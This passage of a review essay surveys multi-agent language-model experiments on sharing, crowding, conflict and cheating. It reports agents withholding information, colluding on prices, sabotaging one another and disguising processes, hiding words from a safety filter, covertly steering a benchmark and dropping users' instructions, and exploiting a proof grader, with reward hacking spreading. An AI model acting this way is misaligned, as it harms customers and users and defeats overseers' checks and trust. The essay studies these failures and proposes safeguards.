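| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest case of inability. Its agents shared readily when a program made the requests, but couldn't manage their own requests and submissions. GPT-4.1-mini did badly at both sharing and managing its own requests and submissions. Yadav and colleagues classify three models as unwilling, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini. All three did very well once they no longer depended on one another's replies.

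This classification is doubtful for o3-mini. Its agents answered 95 per cent of requests when they made the requests themselves, and willing agents should do no worse when a program makes the requests for them. Yet with the program, their score fell from 50 to 17 per cent, perhaps because it sent them too many messages. They still answered 77 per cent of requests. Unwillingness to share does not explain why they submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks for which they had every piece, down from 95 per cent.

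Language models struggle to coordinate even in simpler settings. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tested leading models in minimal games with unfamiliar partners and found that the models reasoned poorly about what their partners would do.

### What the agents wrote

Each turn, every agent also wrote a note of its "private thoughts", which the others couldn't see. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 notes for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting one's own tasks first. These appeared in 39 per cent of o3's notes, 8 per cent of GPT-5-mini's, 3 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's and no more than 0.3 per cent of any other model's.

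The game involves no buying or selling, but o3 used 27 market terms per thousand words and GPT-5-mini used 14, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each used fewer than 2. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". Yadav and colleagues conclude that some models deliberately withheld information, as if they were competing with the agents they had been told to help.

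The evidence for this is strongest for o3. The o3-mini results are evidence against it, since only 0.1 per cent of that model's notes contain phrases about withholding. The games that supplied those notes averaged 27 tasks, so o3-mini agents could do very badly while hardly ever writing about withholding.

Even o3 may have had another reason. One of its agents planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". A sender always keeps its copy, but the instructions printed in the paper only tell agents to "transfer" information, without explaining this. An agent could discover it by checking its own list after sending something, but until then it might reasonably think that sharing information meant losing it.

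Bargaining can also make sense for an agent once others do it. If nine copies of o3 give information only in return for something, the tenth needs something to offer. The notes are imperfect evidence of motive because agents wrote them after listing their actions. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a note may therefore justify a choice already made.

### Protocols, payments and hidden scores

The researchers then tried three changes. The first added a short protocol to the instructions: request everything you need, send what others request, and submit as soon as you can. The second paid the sender $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece it shared truthfully. The third hid the revenue board, public messages and the agent's own earlier notes. The table gives the average number of tasks completed:

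| Model | No change | Protocol | Payment | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

The payment nearly tripled o3's output, which is further evidence that its agents had been able to share information but reluctant to. Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help models that lack competence and payments help models that lack willingness. This holds only in part, because GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, which they class as unwilling, gained more from the protocol than from the payment. The protocol tells agents to send information as well as request it, so it could help with either problem.

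Hiding information helped several models, but it removed three things at once, so the result doesn't establish that seeing other agents' revenue made any of them competitive. Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to do worse without this information, though its results varied widely between games.

The payments came from outside the game, like the outside money that Procaccia and colleagues thought unavoidable for pooled data. The environment ignored duplicates, so agents couldn't be paid twice for sending the same piece to the same recipient, but they could still be paid for sending pieces the recipient didn't need. If every piece reached every agent, the payments would total $900,000, while perfect play earns the group about $2 million.

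A more precise reward depends on how much a message helps. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, trained small open models this way. Each agent sees part of a table of ratings, and the team must find the option with the highest total. A program calculates the probability pᵢ of the correct option given what agent i knows, and adds up

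team surprisal = −Σ log₂ pᵢ.

The reward for a message is the amount by which it reduces this sum. If a message raises the probability that each of two listeners gives the correct answer from a quarter to a half, the reward is 2 bits. Repeating what everyone knows gets no reward, and inventing a rating is penalized. Models trained this way disclosed more of their private information and improved on seven unfamiliar team tasks. However, calculating the reward requires knowing the correct answer, so the method is better suited to training than to rewarding members of a working pool.

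### Newer models

All eight models in the original experiment date from 2025. More recent models are often much better at getting information from teammates. Wu, Pappu and colleagues tested 19 models on several aspects of teamwork in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026). They scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone when given all the facts. In one group of tasks, a teammate has the deciding fact but doesn't realise it matters, so the model has to ask. Flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88 per cent of these tasks, while open-weight models passed 30 per cent. However, groups of Claude agents have still failed to use facts that only one member knew.

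Wu and colleagues also found that general capability predicts much of a model's overall teamwork score. This seems to contradict Yadav and colleagues, but Wu's information tests mainly measure whether a model asks a scripted teammate, not whether it gives its own information to nine others. Wu and colleagues too found that failures often had little to do with unwillingness. In tests of sharing information and taking initiative, the model had recognised the problem in no more than a fifth of the runs it failed.

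*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) removed the instruction to cooperate. Five copies of a model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. In the main comparison, all five had the same functions, and each agent could test each function at only eight points. The researchers scored each agent on its own predictions, so the objectives were independent. The instructions mentioned a message board but not other agents.

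Groups of GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run, Gemini 4 Argon 29 and GPT-6.1 Sol 28. GPT-6 Luna and three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) posted none. Perfect predictions score 1, the maximum, and always guessing the average scores 0.5. Access to the message board raised Argon's score from 0.63 to 0.94 and Astra's and Sol's by about 0.1 each.

Claude Fable 5.1's agents shared information but did not coordinate. They posted about five messages per run, mostly summaries written after finishing their own work, and rarely read each other's summaries. Argon's agents organised themselves early. In one run, an agent asked the others to hold their remaining tests until it had some initial results, and they then tested complementary points. Five agents that divide the work can learn from 40 different points on each function instead of eight.

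In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the board with a file in a shared folder, in which a fictitious agent asked others for their data. Of 150 Luna agents, 149 came across the request and none replied. Some Fable agents thought the request was irrelevant or untrustworthy. Other agents decided that sharing wouldn't improve their own scores. That is a good reason for an agent with its own objective not to share, but it could leave a shared pool empty.

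### Indifferent agents and rivals

Agents that neither gain nor lose by helping are a special case. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured what happens on either side of it. An agent could take a reward of 0.35 for its own work, or give that up and pay a fee to discover a hazard facing another agent. Malenfant varied the fee and the agent's share of the team's reward, and recorded how often the agent chose to help:

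| Model | Helping costs 0.05 | No gain or loss | Helping earns 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 0% | 3% | Over 99% |

A tiny reward can therefore secure help from agents that are otherwise indifferent, but a tiny loss can also end it. Real sharing always uses some computing time, so it would probably leave members of a working collective slightly worse off unless somebody compensated them. Some models follow their payoffs less closely. Claude Fable 5 helped in 98 per cent of the cases where helping reduced its own reward. Its explanations sometimes prioritised the other agent's safety, so it might be less willing to share ordinary findings.

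Rivals are harder to persuade to share because they lose when others gain. In Yadav and colleagues' game, an agent that completed a task took nothing from the others, so a $1,000 payment was enough to make sharing worthwhile. If two companies' agents compete for the same $10,000 contract, and sharing a finding lowers the sender's chance of winning it by 20 percentage points, sharing costs the sender $2,000 on average. Even with a $1,000 payment, the sender would do better to keep the finding to itself.

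## Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents

In Yadav and colleagues' game, agents could do little more than request facts, send them and submit finished work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes less restricted experiments, in which groups of Claude agents worked with their own computers, shared code or markets, in some cases for twelve hours. The models range from Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest, to Mythos 5, the most capable. The agents in a group were usually copies of one model.

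### 266 software flaws against 21

Searching software for security flaws suits a group, because agents can read different code at the same time. Anthropic gave 45 agents a virtual machine each, a shared forum and the same instruction, which was to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked alone, each on a part of the code that the researchers had picked. These are the results for the model Mythos Preview:

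| | Group with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws per million tokens, core code only | About 5 | 3.2 |

The group found more than twelve times as many flaws as the independent agents, but it used about four times as many tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces. It also searched more widely. The independent agents were told to look in the core directories, and roughly half the flaws the group found were outside them. When only flaws in core code are counted, the group's lead per token nearly disappears, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable. That comparison slightly understates the group's efficiency, since it includes the tokens the group spent searching elsewhere.

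The comparison can't isolate the forum's effect, because the group could also search wherever it expected to find the most flaws. A cleaner test would give 45 agents the same freedom but no forum. The forum probably did help, since agents in the group built tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and were still finding new flaws at a steady rate late in the run.

Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The group therefore missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, which suggests that many more remained. If the group had a 12 in 21 chance of finding any given flaw in the core code, the roughly 133 it found there imply a total of about 230, including about 90 that neither method found. This estimate is crude because some flaws are harder to find than others, but it helps explain why the group hadn't run out of flaws to find.

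In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson expects sharing to matter more in real attacks than in this test. One agent can find a flaw contained in a single file by reading that file, but an attacker often has to combine several flaws, and it helps if one agent can tell another what to look for.

All 45 agents had the same goal, so none had a reason to free-ride. The experiment measures what members might gain from a pool but does not show whether agents with separate objectives would contribute to one.

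### Building a game together

An agent that misses a flaw doesn't harm another agent's search, but an agent that changes a shared program can break the others' work. Anthropic had seen this problem earlier, when Claude agents were writing a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run. The agents worked well in parallel while each had a different failing test to fix. But when they began compiling the Linux kernel, which is one giant task, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

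In the 2026 experiments, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent twelve hours building a text-based fantasy browser game. Some groups were told to form teams, others were given a list of teams to form, and in a third version one agent was the chief executive and assigned work to the rest. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, argues that the chief executive failed because it was only a role in a prompt, with no power to cancel work or control a budget.

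Anthropic tracked how many pull requests, or proposed changes to the common code, the agents managed to merge. It also measured how much they worked on the same files. For each file, the measure takes the share of the code that other agents wrote, and then averages over files, giving most weight to those the agent mainly wrote itself. Suppose an agent wrote 90 per cent of one file and 10 per cent of another. Others wrote 0.1 of the first and 0.9 of the second, so its score is

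(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18.

An agent that never touches a file anyone else works on scores 0.

With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the fraction of pull requests that were merged fell steeply as groups grew. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 (Sonnet 4.6) and 980 (Opus 4.6) pull requests but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of what they proposed, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while also sharing code.

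Keeping to their own files is a reasonable way for agents to avoid conflict, but it means they gain little from working as a group. A high merge rate also doesn't mean that the agents built anything worthwhile, since Sonnet 5's games were poor too.

### Whom to believe

A pool of knowledge also depends on members recognising which contributions to trust. Anthropic tested this with an agent that made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't see. The agent relied on reports from four simple scripts acting as scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

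Anthropic compared the agents with two fixed policies, one of believing every scout and one of ignoring the liar once two other scouts had contradicted it. Newer models generally came closer to the second policy. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models dropped to 62 per cent.

A second test had the opposite difficulty. For example, four agents might be choosing between two job candidates. All of them know three strengths of candidate A and one of candidate B, and each also knows one strength of B that the others don't. Each agent therefore knows three strengths of A and two of B, so all four initially prefer A, even though together they know five strengths of B. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

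Anthropic gave groups of four agents 400 choices of this kind per model, about hiring, investments and property. The agents discussed each choice and then voted. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents picked the better option about 85 per cent of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A majority required three of the four votes, so agents voting at random would have picked the better option 31 per cent of the time, and most models did no better than that.

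Groups of people make the same mistake. They discuss what everyone already knows, and a fact only one person knows either never comes up or gets dropped once the group seems to agree. Wu and colleagues found that leading models are good at asking a teammate for a missing fact, but that doesn't help much when nobody suspects one is missing.

More trust would improve results in the hiring test but worsen them in the scout test. A scout's report that disagrees with the rest is usually the lie, while an agent in the hiring group that disagrees with the rest may be the only one that knows something decisive. An agent that ignored every claim no other source supports would soon stop listening to the lying scout, but it would also discard all four of B's hidden strengths. If it believed every claim, it would choose B but also follow the liar down the wrong road.

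An agent can do better by treating claims that other scouts contradict, like the liar's, differently from claims that nobody else can check, like those about B's hidden strengths. But a liar that knew this rule would invent facts that nobody could check. To catch it, the agent needs some reason to trust one source more than another. Anthropic points out that people have institutions for this, such as reputations that deter lying and courts that discount testimony from interested parties. Agents have few equivalents so far, and reputation was the weakest of the four rules in CoopEval.

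Mythos 5 led on both tests, so a model can improve at both. Making agents generally more suspicious is riskier. Anderson writes that when Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, where agents run competing vending businesses. Anthropic attributed this to the combination of that training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out for Opus 4.8.

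### Copies that think alike

Copies of a model often do the same thing when given the same problem, whereas people usually do different things. When 30 agents began building a game at the same moment, 18 of them named their branch (a working copy of the code) "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic asked another group to make something impressive, and over half the agents built either a ray tracer, which renders realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could have compared notes, but those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

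Duplicate titles are harmless, but the agents could also all make the same error at the same time. Anderson recommends always monitoring a group with different AI models from those in it, preferably from a different family, because a monitor of the same kind may fail in the same circumstances. Anthropic expects agents in everyday use to vary more than these did, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

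Similarity among agents could make cooperation easier. An agent that knows the others will copy its choice does best by cooperating. Similarly, the large adviser in Shaki and colleagues' model recommended cooperation to clients who mostly met each other. But in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to one another all settled on the same strategy and then defected at once, which ruined their scores.

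Similarity among agents did the most damage when they competed for a scarce resource. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs. This is a social dilemma, because an agent that makes fewer requests leaves more room for everyone but may lose its turn to agents that don't. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on a protocol, but acknowledges that this would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

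Agents that do agree may harm others outside the agreement. In a pricing experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and had instructions to maximise their own profits. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had agreed on minimum prices. They colluded explicitly, unlike the sellers that Calvano and colleagues or Fish and colleagues studied.

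With no direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny through the public board where they listed their products. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Matching prices alone don't prove it, because sellers with equal costs also reach the same price if they undercut each other down to cost. The test is how far above cost the prices stayed, and Anthropic doesn't report that. Even so, the first version of the experiment is clear evidence that profit-seeking copies of a model will use a private channel against their customers.

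### Do more capable agents crowd a scarce resource?

Two papers from George Washington University examine crowding in a simpler setting. Suppose four agents share a resource that can serve two of them per round, and each requests it half the time. If they decide independently, three or more will request it in 31 per cent of rounds, overloading it. If they always make the same choice, all four request it in half the rounds and none does in the other half, so overloads are more frequent even though average demand is the same.

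In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had language models play this game. An agent gained a point if it made a request when there was room or held back when there wasn't, and otherwise lost a point. Groups of smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, overloaded the resource in 53.8 per cent of rounds. Groups of larger ones, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 72.5 per cent. Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable agents spot the same patterns and so act together.

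The larger models must have been asking too often as well as acting together, because overloads occurred in 72.5 per cent of their rounds. An overload takes at least three requests, so agents that averaged two requests a round could cause one in at most two thirds of rounds, however closely they acted together. The larger models' instructions may have contributed. In a version with three agents and room for one, overloads ranged from 25 per cent of rounds with instructions describing the agents as cautious to 89 per cent with instructions describing them as optimistic. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the mix of personalities may have differed between the large and small models.

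Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, used seven agents built on very small models, of a size that could run inside a car or a medical device without an internet connection. Each model saw how many agents had made requests in recent rounds and forecast the next number. A program turned the forecast into f, the probability that there would be room. The agent then made a request with probability

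p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

where p is how far it follows its own forecast. If f is 0.8, an agent with p at 1 makes a request 80 per cent of the time, and one with p at 0 does the opposite and makes a request 20 per cent of the time. In some versions, agents adjusted p as they learned what worked. In the most elaborate version, they also formed groups with others whose p was similar.

Johnson compared these agents with simple ones that tossed a weighted coin. When the resource had room for fewer than about half of the agents, the coin-tossers caused the fewest overloads, and identical models that learned caused the most. When it had room for clearly more than half, varied models that learned did best and almost never overloaded it. Forming groups helped when the resource was scarce, because the agents usually split into two opposed groups of three and one agent on its own, so at most three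 moved together instead of all seven. With plenty of room, the groups made things slightly worse.

The "intelligence" in Johnson's title refers to variety, learning and group formation, since every version used models of about the same ability. The coin-tossing agents also had an advantage, because Johnson set their request rate to match the capacity exactly, while the other agents never learned what the capacity was.

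Johnson adds that some agents benefit while the system fails. When the resource had room for only one agent, those that followed their forecasts won 84 per cent of rounds in the version with groups, even though the resource overloaded in about 92 per cent. Holding back during an overload counts as a win, so these agents must have won at least three quarters of all rounds by staying away. They were therefore good at predicting overloads but seldom got the resource.

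These results are weak evidence that capability itself causes crowding, and better evidence for Anthropic's explanation. Among the agents that learned, identical ones crowded a scarce resource more than varied ones did. The agents that tossed coins did well because their choices were independent, and capable agents can also choose that way. Mori and Johnson therefore recommend adding randomness to the final decision. But an agent has little reason to restrain itself while others don't, and the commentary on Anthropic's experiments argues that the system should impose quotas and waiting times instead of relying on the agents' discipline.

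### Three agents and three languages

In the experiment that bears most directly on independent objectives, Anthropic gave agents goals that couldn't all be met. Three copies of a model each had to convert the same Python program into a different language, on a machine they could all control. One was told to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

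The agents soon noticed that somebody was undoing their work, and whichever model they ran on, they assumed it was deliberate. They responded with increasingly aggressive sabotage. Agents locked one another out of accounts and ran programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work. Some disguised their programs as routine maintenance or as another agent's code.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent won by force, usually by taking away the others' access; all but one agent gave up; every agent accepted a truce; or the agents never settled. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours, and 98 per cent of Mythos 5's runs ended in a truce. Agents often apologised, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a human to step in. One Opus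 4.8 agent admitted, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", meaning a background program it had hidden.

The 98 per cent figure describes how the conflicts ended but gives little information about what happened before. In some of the Mythos runs, an agent locked the others out before restoring their access and making peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can resort to force more quickly.

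The researchers created the conflict and gave the agents the means to fight, so these numbers don't measure how often agents would fight in ordinary use. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes one case that arose by accident, which the company found through its own monitoring. Agents solving maths problems sometimes started up in the same workspace by mistake. Their goals didn't conflict, but they shared files and a limit on requests. Many of them shut down the others' processes, and some launched decoys or gave their own processes false names. Some wrongly believed that a safety filter was reacting to words in their reasoning, and began to disguise their vocabulary. Agents in a collective can evidently fight each other because they misunderstand what is happening to them, even when their objectives don't conflict.

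### Whom the truce served

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents ended the conflict by agreeing to compare how well the program performed in each language and keep the winner. The Rust agent had already worked out that Rust would probably win. It looked for measures that would favour Rust but seem neutral to the other agents, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded gracefully, abandoning their users' instructions.

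Only one version could run on the shared machine, so at least two of the three users were going to be disappointed. Four hours of sabotage would have left all three with nothing, while the contest at least produced a working program that performed well.

But nobody had asked for the version that performed best. A user might want TypeScript because the staff already know it or because the company's other software uses it, and a speed test doesn't measure either of those things. The agents had permission to convert a program, but not to decide whose request to drop. The terms were also unfair. An even contest would have given each user one chance in three, but the Go agent accepted a much worse chance for its user without checking with that user first.

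The agents in this contest gave away something that belonged to their principals, whereas the agents that signed contracts in CoopEval were bargaining over their own points. The contest meets the first condition of stability fairly well, since no agent wanted to leave the agreement and resume fighting. It fails the fourth, because two of the three agents stopped pursuing their original aims. They negotiated this change openly in a single afternoon, unlike the gradual, unnoticed drift that people usually worry about.

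The truces that ended with a request for human help served the principals much better, because they stopped the damage and left all three options open to the people entitled to choose. Anthropic counts both kinds as truces, so its 98 per cent truce rate doesn't mean that users got what they needed 98 per cent of the time. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* proposes that agents should never be able to decide among themselves whether a user's task is complete, and that the surrounding system should be able to halt them when their instructions conflict.

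Anderson notes that developers want agents to keep to their assigned goals when a group pushes them toward others, but that agents too eager to finish a task may escalate and resist correction. Training alone may not produce agents that avoid both problems. Stopping to ask a human avoids both but delays the work, and developers also want agents that can work for hours unsupervised. Anthropic regards how to balance asking for help with working independently as an open question.

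## A Google DeepMind research group of agents in which cheating spread

Many of the Claude agents that had sabotaged one another eventually asked a human to step in. Agents in a Google DeepMind experiment also appealed for help after some members of their group began submitting fake proofs, but nobody was reading the appeals. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues described the experiment in September 2026 in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. They were studying how a large group of agents collaborates on research and weren't looking for cheating.

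### A hundred agents and 71 problems

The group consisted of 100 agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro language model. According to the technology site tbreak, they had the same model weights and core instructions and differed only in persona, which gave each a randomly chosen area of mathematics. DeepMind told them they were peers at a scientific conference and asked them to work together on 71 problems. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that the problems ranged from simple exercises to unproved conjectures.

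The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library. Whenever an automated grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library for every agent to study.

The agents also competed for problems. Each problem locked permanently to the first agent to solve it, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Their objectives were separate, but each agent's success took a problem away from the other 99.

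DeepMind warned every agent that its proofs had to be genuine, and that DeepMind would detect any attempt to get around the checks and give the attempt no credit. But the grader only looked for a few banned commands, confirmed that the fixed parts of the file were unchanged, and ran Lean to check that the proof was valid. No step checked that the agent had proved the original problem.

### Twenty-seven minutes

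In the first 57 minutes, the group honestly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta, stuck on one of the rest, found a way to make the grader accept a proof of something trivial in place of the real problem. It saved the discovery in its memory. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted the group's proofs for all 34 remaining problems, including the open conjectures.

The library did most of the spreading. Agents that browsed it for good techniques found the fake proofs, worked out how they functioned and copied the method into their own notes. Later, agents also passed it on in messages. Clark gives the final division of the group:

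| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

Only 38 agents knew that cheating was possible, and 14 of them, more than a third, cheated. If the problems had lasted longer, some of the other 62 would have found the fakes, and presumably some of those would have cheated too.

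### Why some agents changed their minds

The converts had seen other agents cheat without consequences. One of them, prover-mu, at first feared losing credit but later wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Another, prover-nu, tried to beat the cheaters with real mathematics and gave up after the cheaters kept claiming problems it was working on.

The threatened penalty would have been too weak even if the grader had caught some of the fakes. An agent got no credit for a rejected fake, but it also got none for a problem it failed to solve. Cheating therefore earns more credit on average whenever a fake is more likely to get past the grader than the agent is to prove the problem honestly before another agent claims it. If the agent's chance of doing so is 1 per cent, the grader would have to catch 99 per cent of fakes to remove the advantage of cheating.

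As cheaters claimed more problems, h fell for everyone else, and agents that had refused to cheat had more reason to start. If a caught cheater also lost the credit for one problem it had already solved, a grader that caught only half the fakes would be enough to deter cheating.

### The whistleblowers

Some agents opposed the cheating, though nobody had asked them to police one another. Prover-beta inspected the library and told three peers privately that they had been "swindled". It demanded that the organisers disqualify the cheaters, and announced in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until the organisers acted. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw with its own test but didn't exploit it. It posted a public warning, filed a report and quit. Several agents, including two that had cheated, suggested repairs to the grader.

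The 24 objectors outnumbered the 14 cheaters but couldn't stop them. Their reports went to a feedback channel that the researchers read only after the run. They had no way to remove a fake from the library, dispute a claimed problem or penalise another agent. A boycott did not hurt the cheaters and left them with fewer rivals. The cheaters also acted so fast that most of the group never learned about the cheating.

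Readiness to report may depend on the model. *The Troy Moment* (2026) tested this by giving single agents tasks they could not complete within the rules, sometimes telling them that a peer had broken the rules. An agent called Fable took the matter to a higher authority in all 53 episodes, whether or not the peer had been punished.

### Sanctions and juries

Paglieri and colleagues argue that a better grader alone would not have solved DeepMind's problem, because agents would keep finding new flaws faster than people could repair them. Drawing on Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources, they recommend penalties that increase with repeated offences, a way to settle disputes, and a say for the agents in making the rules. They also want developers to give agents open communication channels that people can audit. The cheat had spread through the library and message board,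 and the objectors had discovered it through the same channels.

A better grader would still have prevented most of the damage, since a rejected fake doesn't lock a problem or enter the library. But agents might have kept trying, and each attempt would have given them another chance to find a flaw in the grader.

DeepMind has since tested such rules in more than 200 simulations, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026). In these, 100 agents, mostly running on newer Gemini 4 models, worked on 71 conjectures. Without enforcement, between 44 and 50 per cent of proofs were fraudulent, similar to the 34 of 71 in the original run. When agents could review one another's work and impose penalties, they retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender without punishing any honest agent, even though nobody had specifically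 told them to watch for cheating.

This strongly supports the recommendation, but a dishonest coalition of about half the agents could take over the juries and use the same powers to expel honest members. If each jury had five members drawn at random, cheaters making up 14 per cent of the group would hold a majority on about 2 per cent of juries, while a coalition of half the group would hold a majority on 50 per cent. Independent juries and designated "police" resisted takeover better, but someone has to choose them.

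Rules that agents write themselves may also fail when resources are scarce. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) found that self-government in a version of the GovSim fishery raised the chance that the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful. The advantage disappeared when there weren't enough fish to keep all five agents alive.

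### Why agents copy an accepted cheat

One run can't separate the effect of seeing a cheat from the effect of losing problems to cheaters. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to isolate the effect of seeing a cheat. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents wrote programs for problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, but an honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test.

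Some agents could read a record of their teammates' work, which marked code as accepted if it passed. The table gives the percentage that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 9 | 17 |
| One | 96 | 86 | 58 |
| Three | 100 | 94 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

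Agents seem to treat the label "accepted" as permission. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying among Luna agents fell from 96 to 68 per cent. But agents can also learn how to cheat from the code, whatever its label. After an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents that read the record still cheated. This supports Paglieri and colleagues' doubts about relying on better checks.

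Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before a cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82 per cent copied one that the record marked as accepted. The objectors in DeepMind's group faced the harder task, because fakes entered the library only after the grader had accepted them.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each network containing one planted cheater. Every agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12 per cent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent for other agents. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), cheating also spread from small open models to stronger commercial ones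 through code and shared memory.

### Conventions and tipping points

A habit can also spread because agents benefit from doing what others do. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, later published in *Science Advances*). In each round, two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each pick one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if their letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five rounds and doesn't know that it belongs to a larger group.

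Every group still settled on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds, and so did groups of up to 200 agents. In a version with two letters, an agent that matched in its first game almost always kept its letter, and one that failed to match almost always switched. Chance matches therefore led to more matches, until one letter took over. Some letters won more often than others even when agents tested alone had no preference, because agents reacted differently to the same pattern of successes and failures depending on the letters involved.

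The researchers then added agents that always used a different letter. The minority needed to convert everyone else varied enormously:

| Model | Committed minority needed |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | As little as 2%, or one agent in a group of 48 |
| Llama 2 70B | As much as 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None for its weaker convention, which the group abandoned unprompted |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the fourth model, also had a tipping point. For every model, a letter that groups tended to choose anyway was harder to displace. Experiments with people tested minorities of 15 to 35 per cent and found a threshold of about 25 per cent.

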